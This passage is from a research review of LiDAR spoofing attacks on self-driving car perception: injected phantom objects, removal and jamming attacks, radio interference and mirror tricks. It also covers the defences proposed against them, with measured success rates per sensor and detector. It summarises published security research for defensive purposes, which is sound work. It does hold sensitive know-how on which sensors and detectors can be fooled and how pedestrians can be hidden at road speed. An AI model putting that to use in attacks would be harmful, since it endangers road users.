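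The same attack weakened another of Cao and colleagues' suggestions, to combine LiDAR with cameras. Three of the four fused detectors in this part of the tests generally accepted fewer than 5% of isolated phantoms in front of the car carrying the sensors, because the camera images contained no vehicle there. A phantom in line with a real car does match a vehicle in the image, and a single camera image can't be used to determine how far away that vehicle is. In one experiment, 20 randomly scattered false points 7 m behind a real car made a fused detector place the car at the false position, although the real car had 238 points.

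A false object behind a real car is dangerous because the detector may report the real car farther away than it is. In a simulated motorway scenario, Hallyburton and colleagues moved the false points steadily away over one second, and the tracking software estimated that the vehicle ahead was speeding up. A car on adaptive cruise control would then close in on it. In physical tests, the target car sometimes moved but the spoofer and LiDAR were stationary, so the tests don't show that the attack would work between moving cars in traffic.

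*Navigating Threats* describes CARLO as a defence against basic spoofing close in front of the car, and the tests support that description. CARLO was never meant to stop removal attacks. It checks only the boxes that a detector reports, so it can't help when a real car's points disappear and the detector reports no box. *You Can't See Me* (2022), a study of removal attacks, reports that detectors can miss an obstacle even when some of its points remain.

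## Software checks for false objects

CARLO rejects a reported car if too many laser pulses pass through the space it should fill. Later checks also leave the detector unchanged and test other facts about solid objects, such as the shadows they cast or how they reached their current positions. Most start from the boxes the detector reports, so they can expose objects an attacker has added but not ones the attacker has hidden.

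### Shadow-Catcher

A phantom made of a few dozen false points does not cast the LiDAR shadow that a real car does, because most pulses still reach the road behind it. In *Shadow-Catcher*, Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020) first checked whether real objects cast usable shadows by going through 120 KITTI scans by hand. They could assign a shadow to 597 of 607 objects. The other ten were awkwardly placed, such as a person standing right in front of a car.

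Shadow-Catcher takes each box from the detector and calculates how far its shadow should reach:

shadow length = distance to the object's far edge × object height / (sensor height − object height)

The program then looks for points in that area up to 20 cm above the road. Even real shadows contain a few, because boxes are slightly misplaced and taller objects stand farther back, so a point gets the most weight if it lies just behind the object and near the shadow's centre line. The anomaly score is the average weight of the points, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The program treats a shadow that scores above 0.2 as suspicious.

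Because the score is an average, an attacker could make a real car look false by placing a single point in the worst spot of its shadow. A second step guards against this by grouping the points into clusters. Behind a phantom, points from the road usually form many clusters, but 86.2% of real shadows had none. This step distinguished phantoms from real objects with 96% accuracy.

Hau and colleagues tested the check on 600 KITTI scans, each with a fake car, pedestrian or cyclist of at most 200 points added 5 to 8 m ahead. It caught 94% of the phantoms, wrongly flagged 6.9% of real objects and took 3 to 21 ms per object. The scans they labelled by hand had about five objects each. At that density, the first step would flag a real object about once every three scans, though the second step would correct some of these errors.

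Hau and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows exactly how the shadow check works and tries to get a real object rejected. Adding 200 well-placed points to the object's empty shadow was not enough. A phantom that passes the check is easier to create farther from the sensor. Each false point replaces the real return from farther along the same pulse's path, so a phantom with enough points leaves an empty area behind it, as a real car does. Beyond about 10 m, 200 points could produce a convincing shadow, so the researchers put the check's reliable range at 10 m.

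Hallyburton and colleagues rebuilt Shadow-Catcher and got much worse results than the original test, which had used hand-labelled boxes instead of boxes from real detectors. With PointPillars and four fused detectors, 58% to 91% of phantoms in line with a real car got past the check, and it rejected 64% to 97% of real objects. They did not have the original code, so some of the difference may come from their version. But a check that depends on accurate boxes will do worse in a car, where a detector draws the boxes, than it did with labelled ones.

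### Using shadows to find hidden objects

An attack that stops the detector from recognizing a car may leave the car's shadow in the scan. Hau, Demetriou and Lupu (2022) reversed the shadow test in *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*. Their program searches an area 10 m wide and 30 m long in front of the car for empty patches near the road. It traces lines from each patch back to the sensor, collects the points along them, and sets aside those from objects the detector has reported. The remaining points belong to an obstacle that the detector missed.

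Across 7,480 KITTI scans, the program matched 98.4% of 10,426 labelled objects to their shadows. Its false-alarm rate was 11.9%, but many of the false alarms were road dividers and traffic lights, which KITTI doesn't label and a car should avoid anyway. The near edges of its boxes were off by 1.8 m on average. It took 36.5 s per scan, so for now it is suited to analysing recordings after an incident.

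The researchers simulated the attack by deleting an object's label and leaving its points alone, so the result applies to attacks that confuse the detector while the object still returns points. If an attacker removed all the points, the program would find an empty patch with nothing in front of it and would have no obstacle to report. The researchers also left attacks that fill in the shadow with false points for future work.

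### Points that are too sparse for their distance

A nearby car should return far more than the 200 points an attacker can add, but a fixed minimum density would also reject real cars that are close and mostly hidden. Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Exorcising "Wraith"*, instead divided the scene into columns 1 m square and trained a small network to predict, from the points in each column and their distance from the sensor, whether the column contains part of a real object. If too few of the columns under a reported box pass, the check deletes the box.

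The check was tested on KITTI with PointPillars, PointRCNN and PV-RCNN, against three ways of forging a car. In most cases it removed at least 70% of the forged cars, while the best earlier defence removed less than 30% with a similar loss of accuracy. On scans without an attack, average precision (AP) for cars rose by 0.33 to 1.71 points, probably because the check also removes some of the detector's ordinary false alarms. It works only against added objects, and it has had only preliminary testing against an attacker who adapts to it.

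Xiao and colleagues argue that deleting a real object now and then is acceptable. Tracking software typically starts following an object after detecting it in 6 frames in a row, and drops it only after 60 frames without a detection. At 30 frames a second, that is 0.2 s to start and 2 s to drop it. The argument holds for occasional mistakes, but if the check rejected the same half-hidden car in every scan, the software would never start following it.

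### Objects without a past

Real objects rarely appear suddenly 8 m in front of a car. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) describes 3D-TC2, which adds a second network that takes only earlier scans as input, 20 by default. For each cell of an overhead map, the network predicts whether the current scan will show a vehicle, a bike, a pedestrian, something else or background. 3D-TC2 flags a detected car if the network predicted background for most of the cells the car covers.

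You et al. added one phantom to each of 362 nuScenes scans to test 3D-TC2. It caught 98.6% of the phantom cars that fooled PointPillars and 98.3% of those that fooled SECOND. Their recall figure, which covers genuine objects as well as spoofed ones, was about 92%. 3D-TC2 caught only 57% of the phantom pedestrians that fooled PointPillars and 47% of those that fooled SECOND. It caught 95% of the phantom cyclists that fooled PointPillars, but this is weak evidence because the motion network labelled fewer than 10% of the cells inside real cyclists' boxes as cyclists. The check would probably flag many real cyclists too.

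The reported speed of 41 scans a second is partly an estimate, because You and colleagues took the networks' running times from the papers that introduced them. It is also based on using PointPillars as the detector, which takes 16 ms. With SECOND, which takes 50 ms, the total would be about 55 ms a scan, or 18 scans a second.

*ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) compares points directly, so it doesn't rely on the detector's boxes. It estimates how every point moved between scans, shifts the points of the last ten scans to where they should be now, and overlays them on the new scan. It then groups nearby points into clusters and treats any cluster made up entirely of points from the new scan as a phantom. False points can distort the motion estimate by making real points appear to move towards them, so the method penalizes any estimate in which points of the same object move in different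 directions.

The table shows their results on nuScenes for phantoms of up to 200 points. The false-alarm column gives the percentage of clean scans that each check flagged, and the other columns give the percentage of attacked scans that each check caught.

| Check | False alarms | Phantom car | Phantom cyclist | Phantom pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | 47.2 | 48.0 | 49.4 | 48.0 |
| 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 20.7 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 56.9 |
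| 3D-TC2 with SECOND | 19.6 | 98.3 | 45.8 | 47.5 |
| ADoPT | 4.5 | 97.2 | 98.3 | 95.2 |

CARLO did no better than chance here. ADoPT was best overall, but at ten scans a second, its false-alarm rate of 4.5% means a false alarm about every two seconds. For phantom cars of at most 64 points, ADoPT caught 85.4% with 9.3% false alarms. Cho and colleagues used different clustering settings for the two kinds of phantom, picking those that gave the best rates. These results are somewhat optimistic because the kind of phantom would not be known in advance on a real car.

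ADoPT took 2.1 s to reach a decision, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 42 m. A coarser version took 0.7 s and kept about 87% of the accuracy.

Both checks were tested on phantoms that appeared in a single scan, after a clean history. If the attacker keeps up a phantom for several scans, it will have a history of its own. Hallyburton and colleagues did this to ordinary tracking software in a simulated junction scene, adding false points ten times over two seconds and moving them towards the car each time. The tracker accepted eight of the ten detections and predicted a collision about a second later. Cho and colleagues suggest deleting false points as soon as ADoPT finds them, to keep the history clean, but this only works if ADoPT catches the phantom early.

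Neither team tested its check against attackers who try to evade it, or against attacks that hide objects. You et al. expect 3D-TC2 to flag a car that suddenly vanishes, but not one that an attacker has hidden from the start.

### A second LiDAR on the same car

An attack on one LiDAR does not change what another one records. Many self-driving cars have several LiDARs, and software such as Autoware, an open-source driving system, merges their points into one cloud before detection. *Effects of Redundant LiDAR Sensors on Object Hiding Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Lee, Flinchbaugh et al., 2025) tests whether the extra points fill the gap left by a removal attack.

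One study simulated a car with one, two or three 16-beam LiDARs on the roof, in 3,115 scenes, and attacked only the central one. One attack moved up to 400 of an object's points 1 to 3 m back, which broke up its shape. The other deleted a slice of the scan up to 40° wide. In practice, an attacker would delete the slice by making its returns seem to come from so close that the sensor or the car's software discards them.

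Against the first attack, a second LiDAR lowered the success rate for vehicles by about 75%, and three LiDARs lowered it by about 83%. Against the second attack, the reductions were about 65% and 83%. These are relative figures, so an attack that worked 60% of the time on one LiDAR would work about 10% of the time on three. The results for pedestrians are hard to interpret because CenterPoint found fewer than 5% of the simulated pedestrians with a single LiDAR.

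Adding another LiDAR makes the missing points matter less. It does not raise an alarm, so it has no false-alarm rate. Lee and colleagues did not test added objects. Merging the scans would leave a phantom's points in the cloud, so the car would have to compare the scans before merging them to catch it. Lee and colleagues also did not test an attack on several LiDARs at once, which they say would need a separate spoofer for every sensor that covers the target.

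### Scans from neighbouring cars

Other cars can supply a second viewpoint too, if they share their scans. *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method in which each car works out an occupied area for every object, which includes the ground the object covers and the ground it hides from that car. If a neighbouring car can see open road where the first car reports an obstacle, the obstacle lies outside the neighbour's occupied areas, and the first car treats it as false.

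The method also looks for hidden objects. It treats points that belong to no reported object as a sign of an attack and uses a neighbouring car's scan to find what is really there. The car then steers around the overlap between the two cars' occupied areas. The researchers prove that, under their assumptions, this overlap contains every real object in the area both cars scan.

The evidence for the method is a handful of simulated scenes with two cars 20 m apart. The method gave the correct result when there was no attack, when a phantom stood 8 m ahead, and in two versions of an attack that hid a pedestrian. The paper gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or running time.

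The proof assumes that the false points hiding an object stay in the scan. If the sensor discards them for being too close, the first car has no occupied area there, so the overlap is empty and the car could treat the pedestrian's position as safe. The method also assumes that the attacker can spoof only one LiDAR and that the neighbour is honest, because a neighbour that sent false scans could confirm a phantom.

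### Cross-checking with a camera

A camera can expose a phantom on an empty road because the image shows no vehicle there. It helps much less against the frustum attack, which puts the phantom in line with a real car, because the image does not determine how far away that car is.

Hallyburton and colleagues tested this weakness with more than 75 million simulated attacks on KITTI, against three LiDAR-only detectors and four fused ones. For each real car, they varied the number of false points from 2 to 200 and their position from 10 m in front of the car to 30 m behind it. When the real car was 15 to 40 m away, at least one combination produced a phantom in nearly 100% of cases for all seven detectors. For every detector except EPNET, one of the fused ones, about half of the real cars at 35 m also had at least one combination that made them disappear from the output.

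These figures measure how often a working combination exists, so a single attempt would succeed less often. Attacks worked better on distant cars. They mostly failed when the false points were very close to the real car, because the detector merged the two. For nearly all the detectors, the smallest successful phantom averaged fewer than 20 points.

Baidu's Apollo, which detects objects separately in each sensor's data and then combines the results, was also vulnerable. When Hallyburton and colleagues added false points in front of a real car in simulated sensor data, Apollo reported a new object and braked hard to a stop in its lane.

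An object's height in the camera image can rule out large shifts in distance, but not moderate ones unless the detector knows the model of car. If false points make a car 1.5 m high appear to be 32 m away instead of 25 m, its height in the image would match that of a vehicle 1.9 m high at 32 m, which is a normal height for a van.

A stereo camera measures distance directly. With KITTI's cameras, a one-pixel error at 25 m changes the measured distance by about 1.6 m, so a shift of 7 m should stand out. LIFE, a defence from 2021, compares LiDAR with stereo images, but checks distance only at a small set of distinctive points. Hallyburton and colleagues did not run LIFE, but they argue from its design that it would miss their attack. They also quote its developers' admission that it fails when most false points are behind or very near real objects. Stereo cameras can be attacked too, and Bhupathiraju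 and colleagues misled them with repeating patterns.

### Phantoms made of genuine returns

The checks on shadows, empty space and motion look for traces that injected points leave. A roadside mirror can create a phantom without injected points, by reflecting the LiDAR's own pulses onto a real object and back. The sensor calculates positions as if each pulse travelled in a straight line, so it places the object behind the mirror. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence for this case that runs on an ordinary processor and needs no training.

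MirrorGuard searches each scan for large flat surfaces that could be mirrors, then tests the points that appear behind them. A mirror is opaque, so a point that appears behind it can't be a direct return. These points should also be dim, because the light reflects off the mirror twice. A mirror that reflects 80% of light returns only 64% of the power the object would otherwise send back. MirrorGuard holds back the suspicious points for a few scans and deletes them if the evidence persists.

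On nine recordings of a real mirror attack, the MirrorGuard defence removed 96.31% of the phantom object's points, and 98.30% of the points it removed were false. It left 99.99% of the 22.9 million other points in place and took 59 ms per scan on average. In a driving simulator, a car without MirrorGuard stopped for the phantom and the car behind ran into it, while a car with MirrorGuard did not stop for the phantom and was not hit.

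The defence covers only added objects. It works only if the mirror is large enough to register as a flat surface and bright against its surroundings, and if the phantom stays in view for several scans and does not appear too far behind the mirror. Bouferroum and colleagues analyse an attacker who knows every setting and can choose the mirror's size, surface and position to evade the defence. They do not consider curved or moving mirrors or bad weather.

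## Spoofing tests on newer sensors and moving cars

Most of the software checks assume an attacker who can add at most 200 points to a scan, the limit of the equipment Sun and colleagues used in 2020. Within three years, other laboratories could add or erase thousands of points, and by 2025 a team had done so to a car moving at 60 km/h. Newer LiDARs have features that make false objects much harder to create but do less to stop an attacker from hiding real ones.

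### From hundreds of points to thousands

Nearly all the early attacks targeted the Velodyne VLP-16, whose 16 beams each take a measurement every 0.2°, giving 80 points per degree of a scan. In indoor tests for *You Can't See Me*, Yulong Cao, Sara Rampazzi and their co-authors controlled all of the roughly 3,600 points in a 45° sector. At 10 m, that sector is 7.7 m wide, or about two lanes.

PLA-LiDAR, a laser attack that Zizhi Jin and colleagues published in 2023, placed thousands of points. *Navigating Threats* reports that the points had the right shape and position to create or hide an object, and that the attack was also tried with both vehicles moving at similar speeds.

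Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues went further on the same sensor in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023), adding more than 6,000 points across more than 80° of the scan, enough to draw letters, a person or a car. Single points landed within about 10 cm of their intended positions, and the whole pattern shifted by about 35 cm from one scan to the next.

A real car 5 to 8 m ahead fills about 15° of the scan, where a 16-beam sensor can record at most 1,200 points. An attacker with this equipment can spoof the entire rear of the car. Sato and colleagues conclude that attackers no longer need detectors to accept fragments of cars, and that defences like CARLO may fail. They infer this from the point counts, though Sun and colleagues had given a similar warning about their own defences.

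Sato and colleagues also found that distance and daylight limit spoofing less than earlier tests had suggested. In *You Can't See Me*, the attacker controlled about 4,000 points indoors but fewer than 1,000 at 10 m outdoors, and fewer by day than at night. Sato's team controlled 6,514 points at 10 m in daylight, and suspects that the laser beam in the earlier study had spread too widely.

### Erasing a real object

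The removal attack in *You Can't See Me* replaces real returns with false ones very close to the sensor. The sensor or the driving software discards returns that close, which leaves a gap where the object was.

Cao, Rampazzi and their co-authors tested how wide the gap has to be by deleting wider and wider slices from KITTI scans around 100 pedestrians and 100 vehicles, 6 to 28 m away. They chose objects that Apollo had detected with high confidence, which should be the hardest to hide. The table shows the width at which the average confidence fell below the software's own threshold. Autoware groups points into clusters instead of scoring boxes, so its figures are the widths at which the whole cluster had disappeared.

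| Software | Pedestrian | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 2° | 6° |
| Apollo 5.0 | 3° | 15° |
| Autoware | 8° | 23° |

Part of the difference between PointPillars and Apollo comes from their confidence thresholds. Apollo keeps any object above 0.1, while PointPillars requires 0.5 for vehicles and 0.6 for pedestrians.

Detectors that combine LiDAR with a camera also failed, even though the attack did not alter the images. With a 15° slice of the LiDAR point cloud missing, the share of vehicles detected fell from 82% to 6% for AVOD and from 72% to 8% for Frustum-ConvNet. Both need LiDAR points to place a box accurately enough to meet the 0.7 overlap threshold. Autoware's fusion fell from 44% to 1%. It confirms an obstacle only if the camera and LiDAR detections overlap by at least half, so it discards a car that only the camera has detected.

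The researchers then ran Apollo in a driving simulator at up to 32 km/h, with a pedestrian or a stopped car on a crosswalk. Apollo hit obstacles that had been hidden for only 40% of the drive. What matters is how close the car is when the obstacle reappears, because it needs a certain distance to stop:

braking distance = speed² / (2 × deceleration)

A car braking at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, needs 5.6 m to stop from 32 km/h and 20 m from 60 km/h. Any delay before the brakes engage adds to these distances. The simulation assumed that every point in the sector vanished, which real equipment does not always achieve.

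In a real-world test, the researchers drove a car at about 5 km/h towards a traffic cone 5 m ahead. The attack removed at least 90% of the cone's points 92.7% of the time, and all of them 83.6% of the time. Most of the attack's failures came from imprecise aiming.

### Two older checks against a removal attack

*You Can't See Me* also includes tests of two of the older software checks. CARLO did not detect the attack when the object was completely gone, and it made the attack slightly easier. PointPillars alone stopped detecting a vehicle once the missing slice was 8.77° wide on average, but with CARLO added, 7.98° was enough. PointPillars can sometimes still detect a half-erased car from a few points left at its edge, but CARLO then treats those points as a phantom and deletes the box.

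The other check, by Hau, Demetriou and Lupu, searches for shadows without objects. It found none of the missing objects in 80 scans from which the attack had erased every point of an object.

Cao, Rampazzi and their co-authors proposed two replacements. One compares the shadows in a scan with those the detected objects should cast, and raises an alarm if a large shadow is left over. It caught 91.2% of the attacks but flagged 17.5% of the clean scans. The other, simpler one looks for any gap of more than 1° between the horizontal angles of the points the sensor received. It caught all 3,000 simulated attacks and all 611 recorded ones, took 7.9 ms per scan, and passed 99.98% of KITTI's clean scans.

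At ten scans a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.02% would mean one alarm about every eight minutes. This estimate is rough because it rests on one or two flagged scans out of 7,480. The bigger limitation is that the check can only detect an attack that leaves an empty gap. Sato and colleagues' removal attack mostly scatters an object's points to random distances instead of deleting them, so the sector isn't empty.

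### Which of nine LiDARs could be fooled

Sato and colleagues tested nine LiDAR models, whereas almost all earlier teams had tested only one. Three of the nine were first-generation spinning sensors from Velodyne. The other six were newer, and most of them randomly vary the time between pulses. One, the Hesai XT32, fires pulses in pairs and appears to accept only echoes with the right spacing, a feature researchers call pulse fingerprinting. Manufacturers added both features to stop LiDARs on neighbouring cars from interfering with each other.

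The table shows the seven sensors that the researchers compared on both kinds of attack, with the most points they could add or remove.

| Sensor | Protection | False points added | Real points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 (2016) | none | 6,523 | 6,621 |
| Velodyne VLP-32c (2017) | none | 9,711 | 9,711 |
| Ouster OS1-32 (2019) | random timing | 28 | 28 |
| Intel L515 (2019) | random timing | 321 | 206,000 |
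| Livox Horizon (2020) | random timing | 19,182 | 19,200 |
| Hesai XT32 (2020) | fingerprinting | 113 | 113 |
| Robosense Helios 5515 (2021) | random timing | 3,203 | 4,108 |

A large number of false points doesn't mean they can form an object. When a sensor randomizes its timing, the attacker can't predict when it will fire, so the points scatter. The scatter is roughly 1.5 m on the Helios. On the Horizon, false points can land up to 45 m from where the attacker wants them, so the 19,182 points added to its scan were noise.

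The VLP-16 was the only sensor on which the researchers could inject false points in a shape of their choice. The VLP-32c has no random timing, but it fires two beams at once and a false pulse reaches both receivers, so its false points always appear in pairs at the same distance. Every earlier injection attack on detectors had assumed that the attacker could choose the pattern, but researchers had tested that assumption only on the VLP-16, where it holds.

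To remove a point, the attacker only has to move it away from where it belongs. The method in *You Can't See Me* requires predicting the sensor's pulses, and it failed on all the newer sensors. Sato and colleagues therefore used a jamming attack, which floods the sensor with so many false pulses that nearly every measurement in the sector picks one up. It worked on three of the four sensors with random timing. The exception, the OS1-32, uses a less common wavelength for which the researchers had no suitable laser, so its low figures don't show that random timing protected it.

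The researchers parked their sensor behind five real cars. The sensor lost all five, and Apollo's detector missed them for more than ten seconds.

### How far random timing and fingerprinting help

To estimate what these measurements mean for detectors, Sato and colleagues added the scatter they had measured to a simulated car, placed 0 to 14 m ahead in a KITTI scene. They counted an injection as successful if any reported box overlapped the simulated car, a looser rule than requiring an IoU of 0.7.

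Without random timing, the phantom fooled PointPillars and SECOND every time, PV-RCNN 97% of the time, 3DSSD 93% and Part-A² 80%. With random timing, the rates fell to between 16% and 34%, averaged over five sensors' levels of scatter. Even at the Helios's level, the lowest of the five, the phantom fooled PointPillars only 2% of the time.

Training data mattered as much as the sensor. PointPillars accepted 16% of the scattered phantoms when trained on Waymo's data, and the version from Apollo accepted 10%. The same network accepted all of them when trained on nuScenes and 90% when trained on Lyft's driving data. The nuScenes and Lyft versions also reported a car when only 10 of its points remained. Many labelled cars in nuScenes have very few points, which probably taught the network to accept sparse evidence. A carmaker that tests random timing with one detector could badly misjudge how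 much it helps another.

Unlike random timing, fingerprinting protected better against removal than against injection. The XT32 rejected nearly all false pulses, but about 100 got through by chance. In the simulation, 100 points chosen at random from the shape of a car were enough for detectors to report a car, and the injection attack's success rate fell by only 3%. Losing 100 points hardly matters for a nearby car that returns many hundreds, and fingerprinting reduced the removal attack's success rate by 63% on average compared with the VLP-16, while random timing reduced it by 35%.

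Sato and colleagues found that each feature mainly stops one kind of attack, although defenders had expected either one to largely prevent spoofing. No sensor in their table has both. A more complicated fingerprint would let fewer false pulses through, but it needs more laser light per measurement, which eye-safety rules limit.

### Interference without light

Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PhantomLiDAR*, disturbed the sensors' electronics with radio waves instead of false light. They tested five commercial LiDARs, three spinning and two with moving mirrors, and caused distance errors, missing points, false points and a complete shutdown.

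All five detectors kept at least 92% of their normal AP when distance errors of up to 10 cm were added to KITTI scans. Detectors that fuse LiDAR with camera images generally lost less than those that use LiDAR alone.

Adding points worked better. On the VLP-16, the attack added more than 16,000 points, which formed a wall all the way around the sensor. According to Jin and colleagues, previous laser attacks had added at most 3,000 at the same rotation speed. Sato and colleagues' 6,500 is not directly comparable, because the number of points in a scan depends on how fast the sensor spins. Jin and colleagues also made two sensors show the shape of a pedestrian, but did not report how often a detector identified it as a pedestrian.

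In the removal test, the researchers hid a real car from PointPillars by attacking a VLP-16 sensor. Within 1.5 m of the sensor, the attack erased the whole scan and worked from any direction. Its maximum range was 5.5 m. They then tested it on a vehicle moving at less than 10 km/h. When the attacker's car followed close behind, PointPillars missed that car in 436 of 500 scans. When the attack came from the roadside as the victim vehicle turned past at a distance of up to 4 m, PointPillars missed the car in 167 of 200 scans.

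The shutdown needed a distance of 30 to 50 cm but lasted longest, because the sensor stayed off until someone restarted it. The attack's main limitation is its short range, since laser attacks reach much farther. Its main advantage is that it doesn't need careful aiming. Jin and colleagues suggest better shielding and filtering of the electronics and stricter standards for electromagnetic compatibility. They have not tested the attack on a commercial self-driving car, which would have other sensors and safety systems.

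### Attacks on a car at 60 km/h

Until 2025, no one had spoofed the LiDAR of a car at normal road speed. The fastest earlier test with the car moving relative to the attacker was at 5 km/h, in *You Can't See Me*. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues did so in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, using a system that finds and follows a LiDAR automatically. A person drove the car along a closed private road at 10 to 60 km/h, towards a pedestrian standing 2 m to the side of the lane. The researchers attacked from the roadside near the pedestrian, starting when the car was up to 110 m away.

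The tests used two newer sensors: the Horizon, which has random timing, and the Hesai AT128, which has fingerprinting. The AT128 tests used a more concentrated version of the jamming attack. In stationary tests, it removed all the points in a 20° sector, while the earlier version had removed at most 20%. The table shows results at 60 km/h by the car's distance from the pedestrian. The "missed anyway" columns give the share of scans in which the detector missed the pedestrian without an attack.

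| Distance | Random timing: missed anyway | Random timing: attack success | Fingerprinting: missed anyway | Fingerprinting: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

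Against random timing, the attack hid the pedestrian almost completely until the car was 20 m away. Without the attack, the detector would have found the pedestrian in every scan between 10 and 40 m. A car travelling at 60 km/h needs those 20 m just to brake, and it covers another 8 m for every half-second of reaction time. The attack's success rates were about the same at 10 km/h as at 60 km/h.

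The headline figure of 100% for the fingerprinted sensor applies only beyond 40 m. From 20 to 30 m, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack, so the attack had no visible effect there. Sato and colleagues trace the attack's failures at close range to scans in which their equipment did not pick up the sensor's light. The samples are also small. At 60 km/h, a car covers 10 m in 0.6 s, so four runs give about 24 scans per row if the sensor scans ten times a second.

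They also injected a false wall at a fixed place on the road, this time against the VLP-32c, whose firing pattern is predictable. With the car moving at 60 km/h, the wall averaged 248 points when the car was 50 to 60 m away and 1,016 points at 20 to 30 m.

### What the self-driving test car did

Sato and colleagues also ran spoofing tests on a small self-driving test vehicle with a VLP-32c LiDAR and the Autoware software. In the 60 km/h tests, software was not driving the car.

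Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 m short of an inflatable dummy the size of an SUV. Under the removal attack, it failed to detect the dummy and drove into it. The researchers kept the speed to 5 km/h to avoid damage. In the injection test, the vehicle was travelling at 15 km/h when it stopped for a wall that did not exist, and it stayed there until the attack ended.

These are the first physical tests in which spoofing made a self-driving vehicle crash or stop. They do not show how hard such a vehicle would brake at higher speeds, because stopping from 15 km/h takes little more than 1 m at full braking. Sato and colleagues argue that crashes at higher speeds are very likely feasible, since the pedestrian stayed hidden down to the braking distance for 60 km/h. Such crashes would also require driving software that relies on the LiDAR. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on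 vehicle sensors, for a removed object to lead to a collision, LiDAR must dominate the sensor fusion, the attack must be almost continuous, and the target must be close.

The tests took place on flat, straight roads, and the aiming system could follow a sensor only horizontally. Removing a wide sector can overheat the attacker's equipment, according to *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026).

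A second LiDAR is less certain to protect a car on the road than in simulation. Lee and colleagues found that extra roof LiDARs made removal attacks much harder when the attacker targeted only one sensor. Sato and colleagues counter that LiDARs covering the same area interfere with each other, so many cars probably use only one sensor for each area. They also see no technical barrier to attacking several sensors at once, though they did not try it.

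Sato and colleagues' survey of physical spoofing experiments lists eight earlier ones, all by research teams. It documents no attack on a car in traffic, but this is weak evidence that none has happened, because a survey of academic papers could miss a crime. Before publishing, Sato and colleagues warned companies that develop highly automated vehicles with LiDAR. They note that robotaxi operators such as Waymo may have their own countermeasures that outsiders cannot assess.

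### Recognising an attack and slowing down

Sato and colleagues recommend using newer sensors whose timing and fingerprints are as random as possible. They also recommend that the car detect when its LiDAR has stopped giving useful data. Jamming fills a sector with points at random distances, which look nothing like a street, so the researchers expect software to recognise it easily. The car could then slow down. An attacker could still hold up traffic this way, but the car would be less likely to hit someone it could not detect.

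Chip designers are also working on better fingerprints. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) describes a sensor that randomly changes the fingerprint on its pulses for each shot, so that it measures distance only from its own light. The design assumes that an attacker may know how the defence works but cannot predict the next fingerprint. Sato and colleagues had found existing fingerprints too simple to prevent such prediction.

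### Rebuilding a jammed scan

Software can repair almost nothing in a jammed point cloud. Standard noise filters delete some of the scattered points, but they cannot bring back the objects. The real echoes still reach the sensor, however. For each measurement, the sensor records the full waveform (how the light varies over time) but usually reports only the strongest peak. Under attack, that peak is usually false, and the real echo is a smaller peak elsewhere in the same waveform.

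*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) presents PULSAR-Net, a neural network that removes attack signals from the full waveforms. It relies on many modern LiDARs taking several measurements at the same moment. An attacker's beam is wider than the sensor, so it reaches all the receivers at once and leaves the same pattern of peaks in each, while real echoes differ because each laser beam hits something different. The network labels each part of the recording as background, real echo or attack, and deletes the attack. The sensor then picks the strongest remaining peak as usual.

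No large collection of jammed waveforms exists, so the researchers reconstructed waveforms from ordinary nuScenes and KITTI scans and added simulated attack pulses across the front 90°. Without the defence, about 3% of the points were within 0.5 m of their true distance. With five simultaneous measurements, PULSAR-Net raised this to 86% on nuScenes and 90% on KITTI. With one measurement at a time, it reached 68% and 73%, so much of the benefit comes from the waveform itself. Subtracting the average of the simultaneous waveforms reached at most 46%.

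Detectors recovered most of their accuracy, but not all of it. The table shows mAP in the jammed area, with 25 simultaneous measurements.

| Data | Detector | No attack | Jammed | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | PointPillars | 69.87 | 0.00 | 64.03 |
| nuScenes | CenterPoint | 72.72 | 0.00 | 59.08 |
| KITTI | PointPillars | 57.51 | 0.00 | 48.33 |
| KITTI | PV-RCNN | 74.83 | 0.00 | 56.06 |

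The more accurate detectors lost the most, perhaps because they depend more on fine detail that the rebuilt scans lack.

Yoshida and colleagues then jammed a real, production-ready sensor that they had developed with a major LiDAR supplier to output its waveforms. They used the network trained on simulated nuScenes data without adapting it. In four scenes recorded with the sensor parked, CenterPoint's mAP was 67.1 without an attack, 0 under jamming and 69.4 after reconstruction. In three scenes with vehicles moving at up to 30.5 km/h, it was 0.2 under jamming and 63.1 after reconstruction. The driving scenes have no score without an attack because the researchers could not repeat the same drive.

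The reconstruction recovered 92% of the vehicles that jamming had erased in the parked scenes and 73% in the driving scenes. The other 27% in the driving scenes stayed hidden, though a vehicle missed in one scan may reappear in the next. These figures count a vehicle as found at an IoU of 0.4, and the recovery rates would be lower at the usual threshold of 0.7.

The network processes about 32 scans a second on a powerful desktop graphics card, fast enough for a sensor that scans 10 to 20 times a second. A car could also run it only when a simpler program detects jamming. The main obstacle is that most LiDARs discard the waveform inside the sensor. A carmaker therefore cannot add this defence to cars it has already sold, and its supplier would have to change the sensor.

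## Mirrors, roadside objects and tape on the sensor

A detector can also fail when every return comes from the LiDAR's own pulses. An unusual load on a car's roof, a mirror at a junction or a reflective sheet on the road changes the points that reach the detector. Some of these objects appear in traffic by accident, so tests with them also show how detectors handle scenes missing from their training data.

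### Shapes that hide a car

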